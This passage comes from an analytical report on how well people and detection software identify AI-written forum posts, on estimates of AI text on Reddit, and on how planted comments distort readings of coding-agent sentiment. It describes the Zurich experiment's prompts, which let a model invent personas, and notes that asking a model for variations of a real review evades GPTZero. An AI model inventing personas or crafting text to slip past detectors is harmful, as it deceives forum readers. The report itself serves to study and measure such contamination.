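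Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing judged 60 of the articles. They flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers. The inexperienced group tended to suspect any fancy word. The experienced readers knew which words AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", and also noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings.

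This test used longer texts than the others. An article of several hundred words contains many more clues than a tweet or one of the real Amazon reviews, which averaged 36 words. The readers also took much more time. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, which worked out at $15–30 an hour, so each article took about four to eight minutes, including a written explanation. Meng and colleagues told participants to expect 50 reviews to take ten minutes, or 12 seconds each. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the inexperienced group also read articles and did no better than people judging tweets. Longer texts seem to help readers who already know what to look for.

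The kind of practice probably also matters. General familiarity with AI didn't help with the Amazon reviews, and three annotated examples didn't help with the medical answers. The five freelancers, by contrast, often used AI for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. But this is weak evidence that practice caused their skill. Russell and colleagues found one daily user who scored almost perfectly, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, who also did well. People who are already good at judging prose may be more likely to take up that kind of work.

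Individually, the five were less accurate. One caught only 59.3% of the AI articles overall, and none of the 30 that o1-pro had written and made to sound more human. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that included Claude's articles.

Pooling their votes hid most of these mistakes. If five readers judge independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

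P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

On average, the five freelancers were individually right about 91% of the time. The formula then gives 99.4% for their pooled vote, or about two mistakes in 300 articles, close to the one mistake they actually made. For readers who are right 54% of the time, it gives only 57%, so pooling helps good readers much more than poor ones. Replies on a forum are also less independent than the freelancers' votes, since people read each other's accusations before adding their own, and users who call a post AI-written may all be repeating the first person who did.

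Nobody has shown that the freelancers' skill carries over to forum posts. Russell and colleagues expressly made no claim about social media.

### The wider evidence

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Seventeen found no clear evidence that people did better than guessing, and six found that they did. Participants were worse at judging text than voices or images. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly above 50%. In one of them, 576 Hungarian speakers correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written a story 66% of the time.

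The other came from a study of live conversation. Participants warned that their partner might be a chatbot identified it with about 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for those not warned. Only 21 people took part, but a gap that wide suggests a warning can make a large difference. People can ask a conversation partner questions, which they can't do with a review.

Three of the studies in Ramos's review are especially close to public commentary. In one, 151 consumers correctly judged 53.2% of restaurant reviews, and in another, 80 people were right in about half of 800 judgements. In the third, 565 Americans trying to tell bots from people on social media performed at chance level.

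People may have done better than guessing even where a result isn't clearly above 50%. Seven of the 30 studies had fewer than ten judges, and with so few it is hard to tell an accuracy of 65% from one of 50%. Ramos also calculated the uncertainty from the number of judges rather than the number of judgements, which can overstate it. Two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, so Russell's freelancers are not the only skilled readers.

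One of the largest experiments, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), is less informative than its size suggests. It asked 1,054 participants to judge whether fragments of news were written by humans or machines, and concluded that people cannot tell. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgements were divided in the same way, only around 46 of the 2,318 concerned human writing, which leaves very little to compare with. The six models were all old, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The reported total of 2,318 judgements is also inconsistent with the paper's statement that everyone judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000. Loth and colleagues also report that accuracy fell after about 30 fragments as people tired. That seems plausible for someone scrolling through a long thread, but these data are weak evidence for it.

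People asked to pick the human-written text will also choose one when both were written with AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), Tabach showed 251 judges pairs of opinion pieces about remote work and asked which one a human had written. Both writers in each pair had used a chatbot, and most had pasted in its text almost unchanged. Some writers had been warned that detection software would check their work, and judges chose their pieces 54% of the time. Tabach suspects that the judges noticed something that measurements of the text did not capture. But the study used only 41 pieces by 21 writers, so a few pieces that happened to sound natural could explain the result.

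### Undisclosed comments on r/changemyview

In most of these experiments, participants were asked to look for AI, but ordinary forum readers have no such prompt. The University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview is the best-known example of what can happen without one.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on CMV and measure whether they changed people's minds. CMV is a popular, well-moderated forum whose rules forbid AI-generated comments. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how the moderators learned about the project only after it had run for four months. One account argued about immigration as a fictional centre-right man whose wife's parents had come from El Salvador.

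Willison also quotes from the prompts that the team planned to use, which told the model not to lie about "facts and real events" but allowed it to make up a persona and share that persona's past experiences. Under those rules, a model could also invent a month of experience with a coding tool. The researchers later apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators said the experiment was wrong.

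The case shows that AI comments from dozens of accounts can stay on an attentive forum for months without anyone exposing the operation. It doesn't show how often readers recognised the comments as AI-written, because nobody asked them what they thought of the comments. Some readers may have had doubts and scrolled on, or reported a single account without realising there were others. The researchers also read each comment before posting it, so they could have caught obvious blunders that a fully automated account would have published.

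### False suspicion

Participants in the LinkedIn and Amazon tests usually assumed that a person had written what they were reading. In a community that is watching for AI, readers can come to assume that AI wrote it.

*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people decide together whether something is genuine. The posts are mainly photographs, video and digital art, not text. Some members post an item whose origin they already know, to test the others. After 12 hours, a bot turns the comments into a community verdict and separately asks the poster for the answer. Elmas compared the two for 285 posts made over about a year.

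The community was right 72.3% of the time. It missed 24 of the 119 AI items (20%) and wrongly called 55 of the 166 real ones AI (33%). The odds of misjudging a real item rose by roughly 16% a month. Members seem to have got better at catching AI items at a similar pace, though that trend was less certain. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Elmas concludes that the community had become more suspicious of everything rather than better at telling AI items from real ones.

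People tend to choose difficult items when they set a test, so the real photographs on r/RealOrAI probably look stranger than most. The 33% is therefore not a good estimate of the false-alarm rate for ordinary photographs, let alone for forum comments. Part of the rise could also come from posters learning which real pictures fooled people. Even so, the results show that a group can grow more suspicious over a year without becoming noticeably more accurate.

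*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined how often Amazon reviewers allege that an AI wrote a book. The sample contained 863 reviews with one to three stars, covering 78 bestselling books in eight categories. Among reviews of books about generative AI, 35.1% made this allegation. The next highest category was gardening, at 5.7%.

The 35.1% comes from 13 reviews out of 37, across a handful of books. Allowing for sampling error alone, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 22% to 51%. The figure also describes only dissatisfied customers, and Dibia deliberately collected extra one-star reviews. The most frequently accused book still averaged 4.1 stars.

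Dibia measured suspicion and did not establish who or what had written the books, so some of the accusations may be correct. For some books, several reviewers independently cited specific evidence, such as pasted ChatGPT replies or an author who didn't seem to exist. Most of those books were self-published titles about generative AI, a category that may really contain more AI text. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" as little more than an insult for shallow writing.

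Discussions of new AI models, like the generative AI shelf, make readers think about AI authorship because of their subject. People who post in them may therefore be accused of using AI more often than people who post about gardening, even if both groups use chatbots equally often. An accusation can be wrong about the writer, and it can also distract from a true claim. Sam Altman, for example, assumed that posts about moving to Codex were fake although he knew that its growth was real. The problem is worse because people have picked up habits of speech from chatbots, so a word like "delve" is now weaker evidence of AI writing.

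### What a reader's suspicion is worth

Suppose that AI wrote 10% of the posts on a forum, and that a reader correctly identifies 54% of the AI-written posts and 54% of the human ones. This is roughly the accuracy Dawkins and colleagues measured for tweets from fine-tuned models. In 1,000 posts, the reader correctly flags 54 of the 100 AI-written ones and wrongly flags 46% of the 900 human ones, which is 414. Only 54 of the 468 flagged posts, or 11.5%, are AI-written.

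In general, with b for the share of posts that AI wrote (the base rate), h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

P(AI-written, given a flag) = b × h ÷ [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

Before reading a post, the reader could put the chance that AI wrote it at 10%. If the reader then flags it as AI-written, that chance rises to 11.5%, which is hardly worth acting on. If AI wrote half of all posts, the same reader's flags would be right 54% of the time, but only because of the larger share of AI posts, since the reader's ability to recognise them would be the same.

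The table applies the formula to some of the measured rates, again assuming that 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-written. For the LinkedIn test, a "don't know" answer counts as not flagging the post.

| Reader | AI posts flagged, of 100 | Human posts flagged, of 900 | Share of flagged posts that AI wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 54% of the time on both kinds | 54 | 414 | 11.5% |
| Participants judging Amazon reviews | 36 | 308 | 10.4% |
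| Participants judging AI-edited LinkedIn posts | 43 | 202 | 17.6% |
| The five experienced readers, individually, on articles | 87 | 50 | 63.3% |

A forecaster who discarded every post that felt artificial would therefore lose a lot of evidence for very little benefit. The reader with 54% accuracy would discard 414 human posts, almost half of them, and the AI-written share of the rest would fall only from 10% to 8.6%. If the forecaster also distrusts praise, as the Amazon participants did, they will discard favourable human reports more often than unfavourable ones, and the remaining reports will make the model look worse than its users found it.

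If even an experienced reader identified AI-written posts at the rates measured on articles, they would be wrong about more than a third of the posts they flagged. Some of the correctly flagged posts would be honest ones written with AI assistance.

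## Detection software and estimates of prevalence

The best detectors are far more accurate than most human readers on long texts written entirely by AI. They miss much more AI writing in forum posts, which are often short, informal or only partly AI-written. But researchers can measure a detector's error rates and correct for them, so software that is unreliable on a single post may still give a fair estimate of how much of a forum's text is AI-written.

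### How detectors work

Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and AI writing tends to use more probable words than human writing does. The simplest method averages the log probabilities of the words in the text and treats a high average as a sign of AI. But some sentences, such as "thanks in advance for your help", are predictable whoever writes them.

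Fast-DetectGPT allows for this by comparing each word with what the model would typically have chosen at that point. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, use this score, which in words is

d = (total log-probability of the actual words − total the model would expect) ÷ √(total variance)

Suppose a post begins "The agent crashed and I lost my", and the model gives "work" a probability of 50%, "data" 30% and "patience" 20%. The expected log-probability is −1.03. "Work" has a log-probability of −0.69, so it adds 0.34 to the numerator. "Patience", at −1.61, subtracts 0.58. A text with many likely words such as "work" gets a high score and looks machine-written.

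If the average surplus per word stays the same, the detector's score grows with the square root of the text's length, because the numerator grows in proportion to length and the denominator grows with its square root. A 400-word post therefore scores about twice as high as a 100-word post in the same style, and a 20-word comment provides very little evidence. Binoculars, another statistical detector, compares the results from two language models and does somewhat better on short texts.

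Classifiers are neural networks that learn from texts labelled as human or AI. GPTZero and Pangram, two widely used commercial detectors, are both classifiers. Pangram's developers train it on human texts and AI texts written to match them closely, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Matching makes it harder for the network to rely on differences in subject. A classifier can detect patterns in writing that nobody has put in a formula, but it may not recognise those of a model released after it was trained.

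### Short, informal and edited posts

Length is not the only thing that makes comments hard to classify. They contain slang, typos and usernames, which are hard for any language model to predict, and many classifiers were trained on news articles and essays. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) chose Fast-DetectGPT for their study of Reddit, *Machines in the Crowd?*, partly for this reason and partly for its speed, since they had millions of comments to score.

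Dawkins and colleagues also tested detectors on the tweets that people had found so hard to recognise, which came from fine-tuned models. Under ideal conditions, they trained a classifier on tweets from the same model it would be tested on. They also tested off-the-shelf detectors without extra training. Humans wrote half of the tweets in each test, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| How GPT-4o produced the tweets | Classifier trained on the same model's tweets | GPTZero | Binoculars |
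|---|---|---|---|
| From a description of a topic and an opinion | 99.9% | 94.5% | 56.9% |
| As ten variations on a real tweet | 86.7% | 62.3% | 52.6% |
| From a description, after fine-tuning on 2,000 real tweets | 71.6% | 49.4% | 49.9% |

Even the 71.6% is optimistic, because someone running a campaign has no reason to publish their fine-tuned model. Classifiers trained on tweets from the ordinary models instead were between 50% and 56% accurate on tweets from the fine-tuned ones. Training on tweets from a closely related model was only a partial substitute. One classifier scored 86.4% on a small fine-tuned Llama model when trained on that model's own tweets, but 78.2% when trained on tweets from a version fine-tuned on more of the same data.

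The result in the middle row of the table may be more worrying, because the method requires no fine-tuning. A marketer could give a model one real customer's review, ask for ten variations, and probably get them past GPTZero much more often than reviews produced by a plain request. However, Dawkins and colleagues expected detectors to work better on Reddit, where posts tend to be longer than tweets.

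Editing complicates detection because an AI-assisted post may have no single correct label. GPTZero and Pangram both have a label for mixed text, but it is less reliable than their labels for wholly human or wholly AI text.

### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Companies that sell detection software advertise nearly perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists Pangram's claim of 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text and GPTZero's claim of 99.76% average accuracy with a 0.08% false-alarm rate.

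Outside tests mostly support the low false-alarm rates. In October 2026, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* reported that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, or 0.02%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark that includes Reddit posts, and neither flagged any of them. That sample is too small to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate, because a detector with that rate would still have a 13% chance of flagging none of the 200 texts.

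Detectors raise more false alarms when a user counts the "mixed" label as a sign of AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes a test of GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors very rarely called these essays AI-written. Counting "mixed" results and accepting less confident verdicts multiplied GPTZero's false alarms by about ten. Pangram's false alarms also rose sharply when "mixed" results were counted.

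Results on missed AI text are much less consistent. In the test with the 200 human texts, both detectors also caught every text that three recent AI models had generated. In the test on scientific abstracts, Pangram's miss rate for AI-rewritten abstracts ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The researchers used the most generous scoring, counting a miss only when Pangram called the text fully human. The miss rate depended strongly on which version of a model did the rewriting. The most likely reason for the difference between the tests is that the abstracts began as human writing. If so, Pangram may miss honest reviews that a chatbot reworded, even if it catches fake ones that a chatbot invented.

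Good detectors can disagree about the same text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first, with an average score of 0.982, and GPTZero second, with 0.909. Originality.ai, a third commercial product, caught more AI text but wrongly flagged more human text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 news articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI. Nobody knew whether a person or AI had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

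Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) acknowledges that detectors sometimes misclassify individual documents in both directions. Pew compared two of Pangram's models, one of them free to download, and found that they agreed on 96% of web pages. Even mediocre detectors would agree on most pages, because most are written by humans. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.61. If the two models flagged similar numbers of pages as AI-written, these figures imply that they agreed on fewer than half of the pages that at least one flagged.

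False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. Ibrahim and Zaki cite earlier research that found detectors biased against people writing in a second language. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a free OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by users who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5% of general Reddit posts. The difference is small, some of the posts may have been AI-written, and the detector dates from the time of GPT-2. People still use such tools because they are free, but an OpenAI detector of the same type correctly classified only 38% of a mix of Dawkins's GPT-4o tweets and human tweets, which is worse than guessing.

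### From flagged posts to a share of posts

The posts a detector flags are a mixture of AI-written posts that it caught and human posts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a detector flags 6% of a forum's posts and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. The true share is 4 ÷ 68, or 5.9%, if the detector's hit rate is 70%, but 4 ÷ 28, or 14.3%, if its hit rate is only 30%. The table gives the true share for other error rates, always with 6% flagged.

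| Hit rate | No false alarms | 2% false alarms | 4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.6% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 20.0% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

If software flags 6% of a forum's posts, AI could have written 3% of them or 20%, depending on how often the detector flags human posts (its false-alarm rate) and how often it catches AI posts (its hit rate). The false-alarm rate is easier to measure. Hardly anyone used AI to write posts before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so researchers can run the detector on older posts and count how many it flags. To estimate the hit rate, they have AI models write similar posts and count how many the detector catches, but they have to guess which models and prompts real posters use.

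In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate false alarms and texts of known origin to estimate hit rates, which they allowed to differ between languages. Binoculars caught only 15.1% of the AI text in a test covering languages other than English. The team estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share ranged from 11.6% on the best-connected sites to 27.5% on the least connected, so the average for the whole web is a poor estimate for any one forum.

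Pew Research Center estimated the figure at about 10% of English-language pages sampled in July 2026, without correcting for the detector's errors. The two projects also selected pages differently, so the correction may explain only part of the difference between their estimates.

The example with the 70% hit rate also shows why a forum-wide estimate can be useful when a verdict on one post is not. Out of 1,000 posts, about 59 are AI-written. The detector catches 41 of them and wrongly flags 19 human posts. A moderator who removed all 60 flagged posts would also remove those 19. An analyst who only wants the forum's AI share doesn't need to know which 19 they were, as long as the error rates are about right. With a sample of this size, chance alone would put the estimate between about 4% and 8%, and a larger sample would narrow that range.

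Pooling several texts from one source can also help. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) describes a detector that judges a whole website from several of its pages. It correctly classified all of the test sites, which came from a collection of 120 sites of known origin. The same approach might work for an account with many long posts. If errors were independent, then at the error rates above, a person who wrote ten posts unaided would have less than a 0.1% chance of having three or more flagged. But the errors aren't fully independent, because someone whose style triggers one false alarm will probably trigger others.

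Comparisons over time have an advantage, because a constant false-alarm rate cancels out:

change in flagged share = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × change in true share

A change in a detector's hit rate can distort estimates of how the prevalence of AI text changes over time. Suppose AI writes 10% of a forum's posts throughout a year, but posters switch to newer models and the share of AI posts the detector catches falls from 70% to 30%. If it also wrongly flags 2% of human posts, the total flagged share would drop from 8.8% to 4.8%, and AI text would seem to be declining.

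### How much of Reddit is AI-written

La Cava and colleagues collected 38 million comments posted between 2022 and 2024 in 51 large Reddit forums. They kept only those of at least 250 tokens (somewhat under 200 words), which left nine million, about a quarter of the total. They counted a comment as machine-generated only if the detector put the probability at 0.99 or higher.

By this strict standard, there was little AI text on Reddit, though its monthly share peaked at up to 9% in some forums. The share reached 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023, and 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% in r/askscience that July. In r/politics it never exceeded 1.3%.

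The r/teenagers peak is doubtful. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out, and the researchers found that these were repetitive and had little punctuation. They suggest that primitive text generators produced them. Teenagers pasting the same line over and over seem at least as likely, because repetition makes text predictable and Fast-DetectGPT classifies predictable text as machine-written.

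La Cava and colleagues call their estimate very conservative, and lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled it. But the extra comments could be AI text that the stricter threshold had missed, human text, or a mix of both. The researchers did not apply a correction that could have separated the two. They also cite an earlier study that used a trained classifier to estimate that about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated.

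A forum-wide percentage can also miss a small campaign. The University of Zurich researchers were posting AI comments on r/changemyview, one of the 51 forums in La Cava's data, during the last two months that the data covers. A few dozen accounts would hardly change the monthly figure for such a busy forum.

In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki studied a narrower question, whether people had stopped asking strangers for advice after ChatGPT appeared. To answer it, they had to rule out that AI-written posts were hiding a decline. They compared informational forums such as r/learnpython and r/techsupport with hobby forums such as r/knitting, using samples from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They averaged the detector's scores for each forum, without labelling any post as AI, and subtracted the change in the hobby forums from the change in the informational ones. This subtraction cancels any fixed bias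 in the detector.

The average score for posts fell in both kinds of forum, but by 0.053 less in the informational forums than in the hobby ones. To convert this difference into a share of posts, the researchers had AI models write similar posts and measured how much higher those scored than human ones. The gap was 2.48 for GPT-4o, so the estimated extra AI share in the informational forums was 0.053 ÷ 2.48, or about 2.1 percentage points. Posts by GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, were harder to tell from human writing, and using that model raised the estimate to 3.4 points.

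The comments showed no such relative rise. Binoculars, calibrated on GPT-4o, put the difference at −0.5 points, with an interval from −3.0 to +2.2. This doesn't show that AI comments are rare, because the difference would also be zero if they had become equally common in both kinds of forum. Neither detector could reliably recognise comments by GLM-5.2 or by DeepSeek-V3, which people were already using widely in that period. Fast-DetectGPT would score a random GLM-5.2 comment higher than a random human one only 55% of the time, where 50% is chance. Ibrahim and Zaki say that their results can't be used to estimate how much machine-written text is on Reddit.

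Pangram itself published more recent figures in July 2026, covering about a million posts of at least 50 words. Its browser extension had scanned posts since late April as consenting users scrolled past them on five platforms. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* reports that Reddit had the lowest AI share, at 4.4%. Replies there were 98.1% human, but 11.6% of the posts that start a thread were AI-written, and the gap remained when Pangram compared texts of similar length. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, Pangram classed 3% of Reddit posts between 50 and 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13% of longer ones. The figures for LinkedIn were 30% and 41%.

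Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, considers these figures a lower bound because people who install a detector probably avoid AI posts more than others do. *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, the 404 Media article that quotes him, discloses that Pangram used to advertise with the outlet. Pangram benefits from high numbers because it sells detection, and its users may visit different forums from most people.

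Even so, the independent tests suggest that false alarms account for little of the 4.4%, as long as Pangram wrongly flags Reddit posts as rarely as it does scientific abstracts. Missed AI text is probably the larger error. If Pangram misses AI-written Reddit posts as often as it missed the rewritten abstracts, the true share would be between 6% and 8%.

### Forums about AI models

None of these studies gives a figure for a forum devoted to AI models, and no systematic measurement of one appears to exist. The closest figure comes from Siege Media's *AI use in Reddit citations*, a marketing agency's study of 802 Reddit posts cited in AI search answers in early 2026. It reports an AI share of 40% for r/ClaudeAI, but this represents two flagged posts out of five, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The agency also counted as AI the posts that Pangram had marked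 only as "possibly" AI, and posts that AI search cites may not be typical of the forum.

In *How much of HN is AI?*, the blogger lcamtuf looked at the top five Hacker News stories for each day of February 2026. On all but three days, at least one was about AI. Pangram flagged some of the stories as AI-written, and after reading them lcamtuf agreed and thought Pangram had missed a couple more. The check did not cover the comments, where people usually describe what a model did for them.

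AI forums may contain more AI text than Reddit as a whole. Their members already have chatbots open, and La Cava and colleagues found more AI text in forums about technical knowledge than in most others. But many posts about a new model are short replies, which Pangram found to be almost entirely human. An analyst could find out by running a detector on a few thousand posts and applying the correction formula, but would need posts from before ChatGPT's release to measure the false-alarm rate. Forums about ChatGPT or Claude have none, so the analyst would have to use older posts from a similar forum, such as one about programming.

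### AI-written text and real users

Even an accurate AI share for r/ClaudeAI would not measure its contamination rate. LinkedIn had by far the most AI text in Pangram's data, although its members generally post under their own names and job titles. For years the site had an AI writing tool built into its post editor. Much of its AI text probably comes from real people who use a chatbot to word their posts. Many members of a forum for software engineers may well do the same, especially those who speak English as a second language.

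La Cava and colleagues' data on individual users is consistent with this. About 2% of active users accounted for all the comments flagged as AI, and typically only 10% to 40% of those users' comments were flagged. This pattern could come from people who occasionally use a chatbot, or from fully automated accounts if the detector missed most of their posts.

Fake accounts can operate without AI. Many of the profiles that Cyabra judged fake in the DeepSeek case had pasted identical comments, and an AI-text detector would not flag these if a person had written the original.

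## How synthetic posts bias a judgement

In October 2025 a developer who posts as waprin published a dashboard comparing what Reddit users said about two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It drew on more than 500 comments. About 65% of them favoured Codex, and those comments had 79.9% of the upvotes. Nobody has shown that a fake or paid account wrote any of them. But a reader can work out how misleading the two percentages would be if some accounts were fake, without identifying those accounts.

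waprin's *Lois & Clark*, the code behind the dashboard, searches three forums (r/ClaudeCode, r/codex and r/ChatGPTCoding) for threads that mention both products and downloads every comment in them. Claude then sorts each comment into one of nine categories, such as "codex_better", "equal" or "off_topic", for about half a cent per comment. Visitors can count each comment once or weight it by its upvotes. The documentation mentions tools for cleaning the data by hand, but no check on the accounts that posted the comments.

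When waprin shared the dashboard on Hacker News, some readers suspected bots. In the thread, which the site frontpage reproduces, one wrote that OpenAI seemed to have the larger "bot army", and another found it hard to believe that such discussions weren't heavily astroturfed. Neither offered evidence. Others had more ordinary explanations. Codex had more generous usage limits, and pricing was the most discussed theme. Anthropic had tightened its own limits, which probably affected its most committed users most. The dashboard also left out r/ClaudeAI, a much larger forum. The dashboard's 65% would therefore be a poor guide to which tool writes better code even if every comment were genuine.

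### How far the majority could move

Suppose there were exactly 500 comments, each favouring one of the tools, and 325 (65%) favoured Codex. If 75 of the 500 (15%) were planted and all 75 praised Codex, then 250 of the 425 genuine comments favoured it, or 58.8%. If all 75 praised Claude Code instead, then 325 of the 425 genuine comments favoured Codex, or 76.5%.

In general, let x be the observed share for Codex, e the contamination rate, t the share among genuine comments and f the share among planted ones. Then

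x = (1 − e)t + ef, so t = (x − ef) ÷ (1 − e)

The reader doesn't know f, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two values gives the limits:

(x − e) ÷ (1 − e) ≤ t ≤ x ÷ (1 − e)

A result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. The range widens as e grows, so a reader who knows only that contamination is *at most* 15% can use the range for 15%. The last column of the table applies the same formula to upvotes, with e as the contaminated share of upvotes.

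| Contamination at most | Genuine comments favouring Codex | Genuine upvotes favouring Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 79.9% |
| 9% | 61.5–71.4% | 77.9–87.8% |
| 15% | 58.8–76.5% | 76.4–94.0% |
| 30% | 50.0–92.9% | 71.3–100% |
| 60% | 12.5–100% | 49.8–100% |

The 9% is close to the highest monthly share of machine-written comments that La Cava and colleagues found in any Reddit forum they studied. The 15% is Cyabra's figure for fake profiles on X in the DeepSeek case. Nobody has measured the contamination rate in these three forums.

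The Codex majority can vanish only if e reaches 2x − 1, or 30%. That would take 150 planted comments, all on the same side. One marketing agency charges about $71 per mention, so they would cost less than $11,000. At that price, the main obstacle might be getting them past the moderators of three forums.

The economists Horowitz and Manski derived these limits for any data that contain errors in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), and published a later version in Econometrica as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). Statisticians had mostly looked for averages that a few bad data points would not move far. Horowitz and Manski argued that if all one knows is a ceiling on the error rate, it makes more sense to report the whole range of true values compatible with the data. Analysts may object to naming a ceiling, often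 on thin evidence, but Horowitz and Manski answered that without one, nobody can say how far off the single figure might be. Someone who quotes the 65% as the opinion of real users in effect assumes that no comments were planted, or that the planted comments split the same way as the genuine ones.

They also derived a wider range, x − e to x + e, for cases where the false data come from people whose real values also matter. Suppose the 75 suspect comments came from real users whom somebody had paid, and the reader wants to know what all 500 people think. If all 75 praised Codex but privately preferred Claude Code, the true share preferring Codex was 250 out of 500. If all 75 praised Claude Code but privately preferred Codex, it was 400 out of 500. The range is now 50% to 80%, and the majority can disappear at 15% contamination instead of 30%.

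Horowitz and Manski's own example was US household income in 1989. Official data put 51.5% of households below $30,000, but the Census Bureau had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of all households in the data. The true share was therefore between 44.8% and 58.6% among households that had answered in full, and between 39.4% and 63.6% among all households.

These ranges all cover the worst cases, and a reader who knows something about the campaigns can narrow them. For example, if 15% of the comments were fake and rival marketers had planted equal numbers for each tool, 67.6% of genuine users would have favoured Codex, and the fakes would have made its lead look smaller than it was.

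### Why upvotes need their own rate

Comments and upvotes come from different accounts, and a few comments can collect most of the upvotes. If five of 500 comments get 200 upvotes each and the other 495 get two each, one planted comment among the five makes up 0.2% of the comments but gets about 10% of the upvotes.

On the dashboard, the average comment favouring Codex had about twice as many upvotes as the average comment favouring Claude Code. If genuine upvotes had split 65 to 35, as the comments did, around 43% of all upvotes would have to be planted to produce Codex's 79.9% share. That seems high. More likely, a few popular comments account for much of the gap, or fans of Codex voted more in these threads.

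AI-written text may also attract more votes from real people. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored about a million LinkedIn posts with an AI detector whose scale runs from 0 to 1. They compared posts by the same author and found that each increase of 0.1 went with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that held across the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16% more than one written without AI. Most of the difference disappeared once they allowed for length and links, since the AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links. The study can't show that AI caused the extra attention, and Reddit may work differently. Even if AI did cause it, the effect on this calculation would be small, and much smaller than the effect of buying votes. If planted comments made up 15% of the total and each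 got 16% more upvotes than the others, they would get 17% of the upvotes.

Upvotes from real people can also mislead. A person can upvote a comment without having tried either tool, or even without reading it, as one programmer did with the "coding at 60" post. Such votes count as contamination too, so much of the 79.9% may be contaminated even if nobody bought a vote. The Codex majority among upvotes could vanish if 60% of them were contaminated, and that level is less far-fetched than it looks. The unweighted 65% is the safer starting point.

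### What one report is worth

Most readers see a few comments and no dashboard, so they have to decide how much one piece of praise should change their minds. Suppose that a user praises a model with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.2 if it is not, and complains the rest of the time. One honest piece of praise multiplies the odds that the model is good by 3 (0.6 ÷ 0.2), so a reader who gave the model a 50% chance of being good should move to 75%.

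Now suppose that 20% of reports are planted and that 90% of those praise the model whether or not it is good. The factor becomes

(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.66 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 1.9

The same reader should now move only to 66%. After ten independent pieces of praise, the odds rise about 760-fold instead of 59,000-fold.

Planted praise barely weakens complaints as evidence. An honest complaint multiplies the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. With the planted praise mixed in, the factor is 0.34 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.52. Few of the planted posts are complaints, so a complaint is still probably genuine. If a competitor were planting complaints instead, complaints would lose most of their value as evidence and praise would lose little.

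A reader who ignores the contamination and keeps using the factors 3 and 0.5 becomes more confident in a model whenever more than about 39% of the reports praise it. For a poor model, 20% of honest users' reports are praise, and planted posts push the overall share above 39% once they make up about 27% of the total. Beyond that point, reading more reports makes the reader more confident that the poor model is good.

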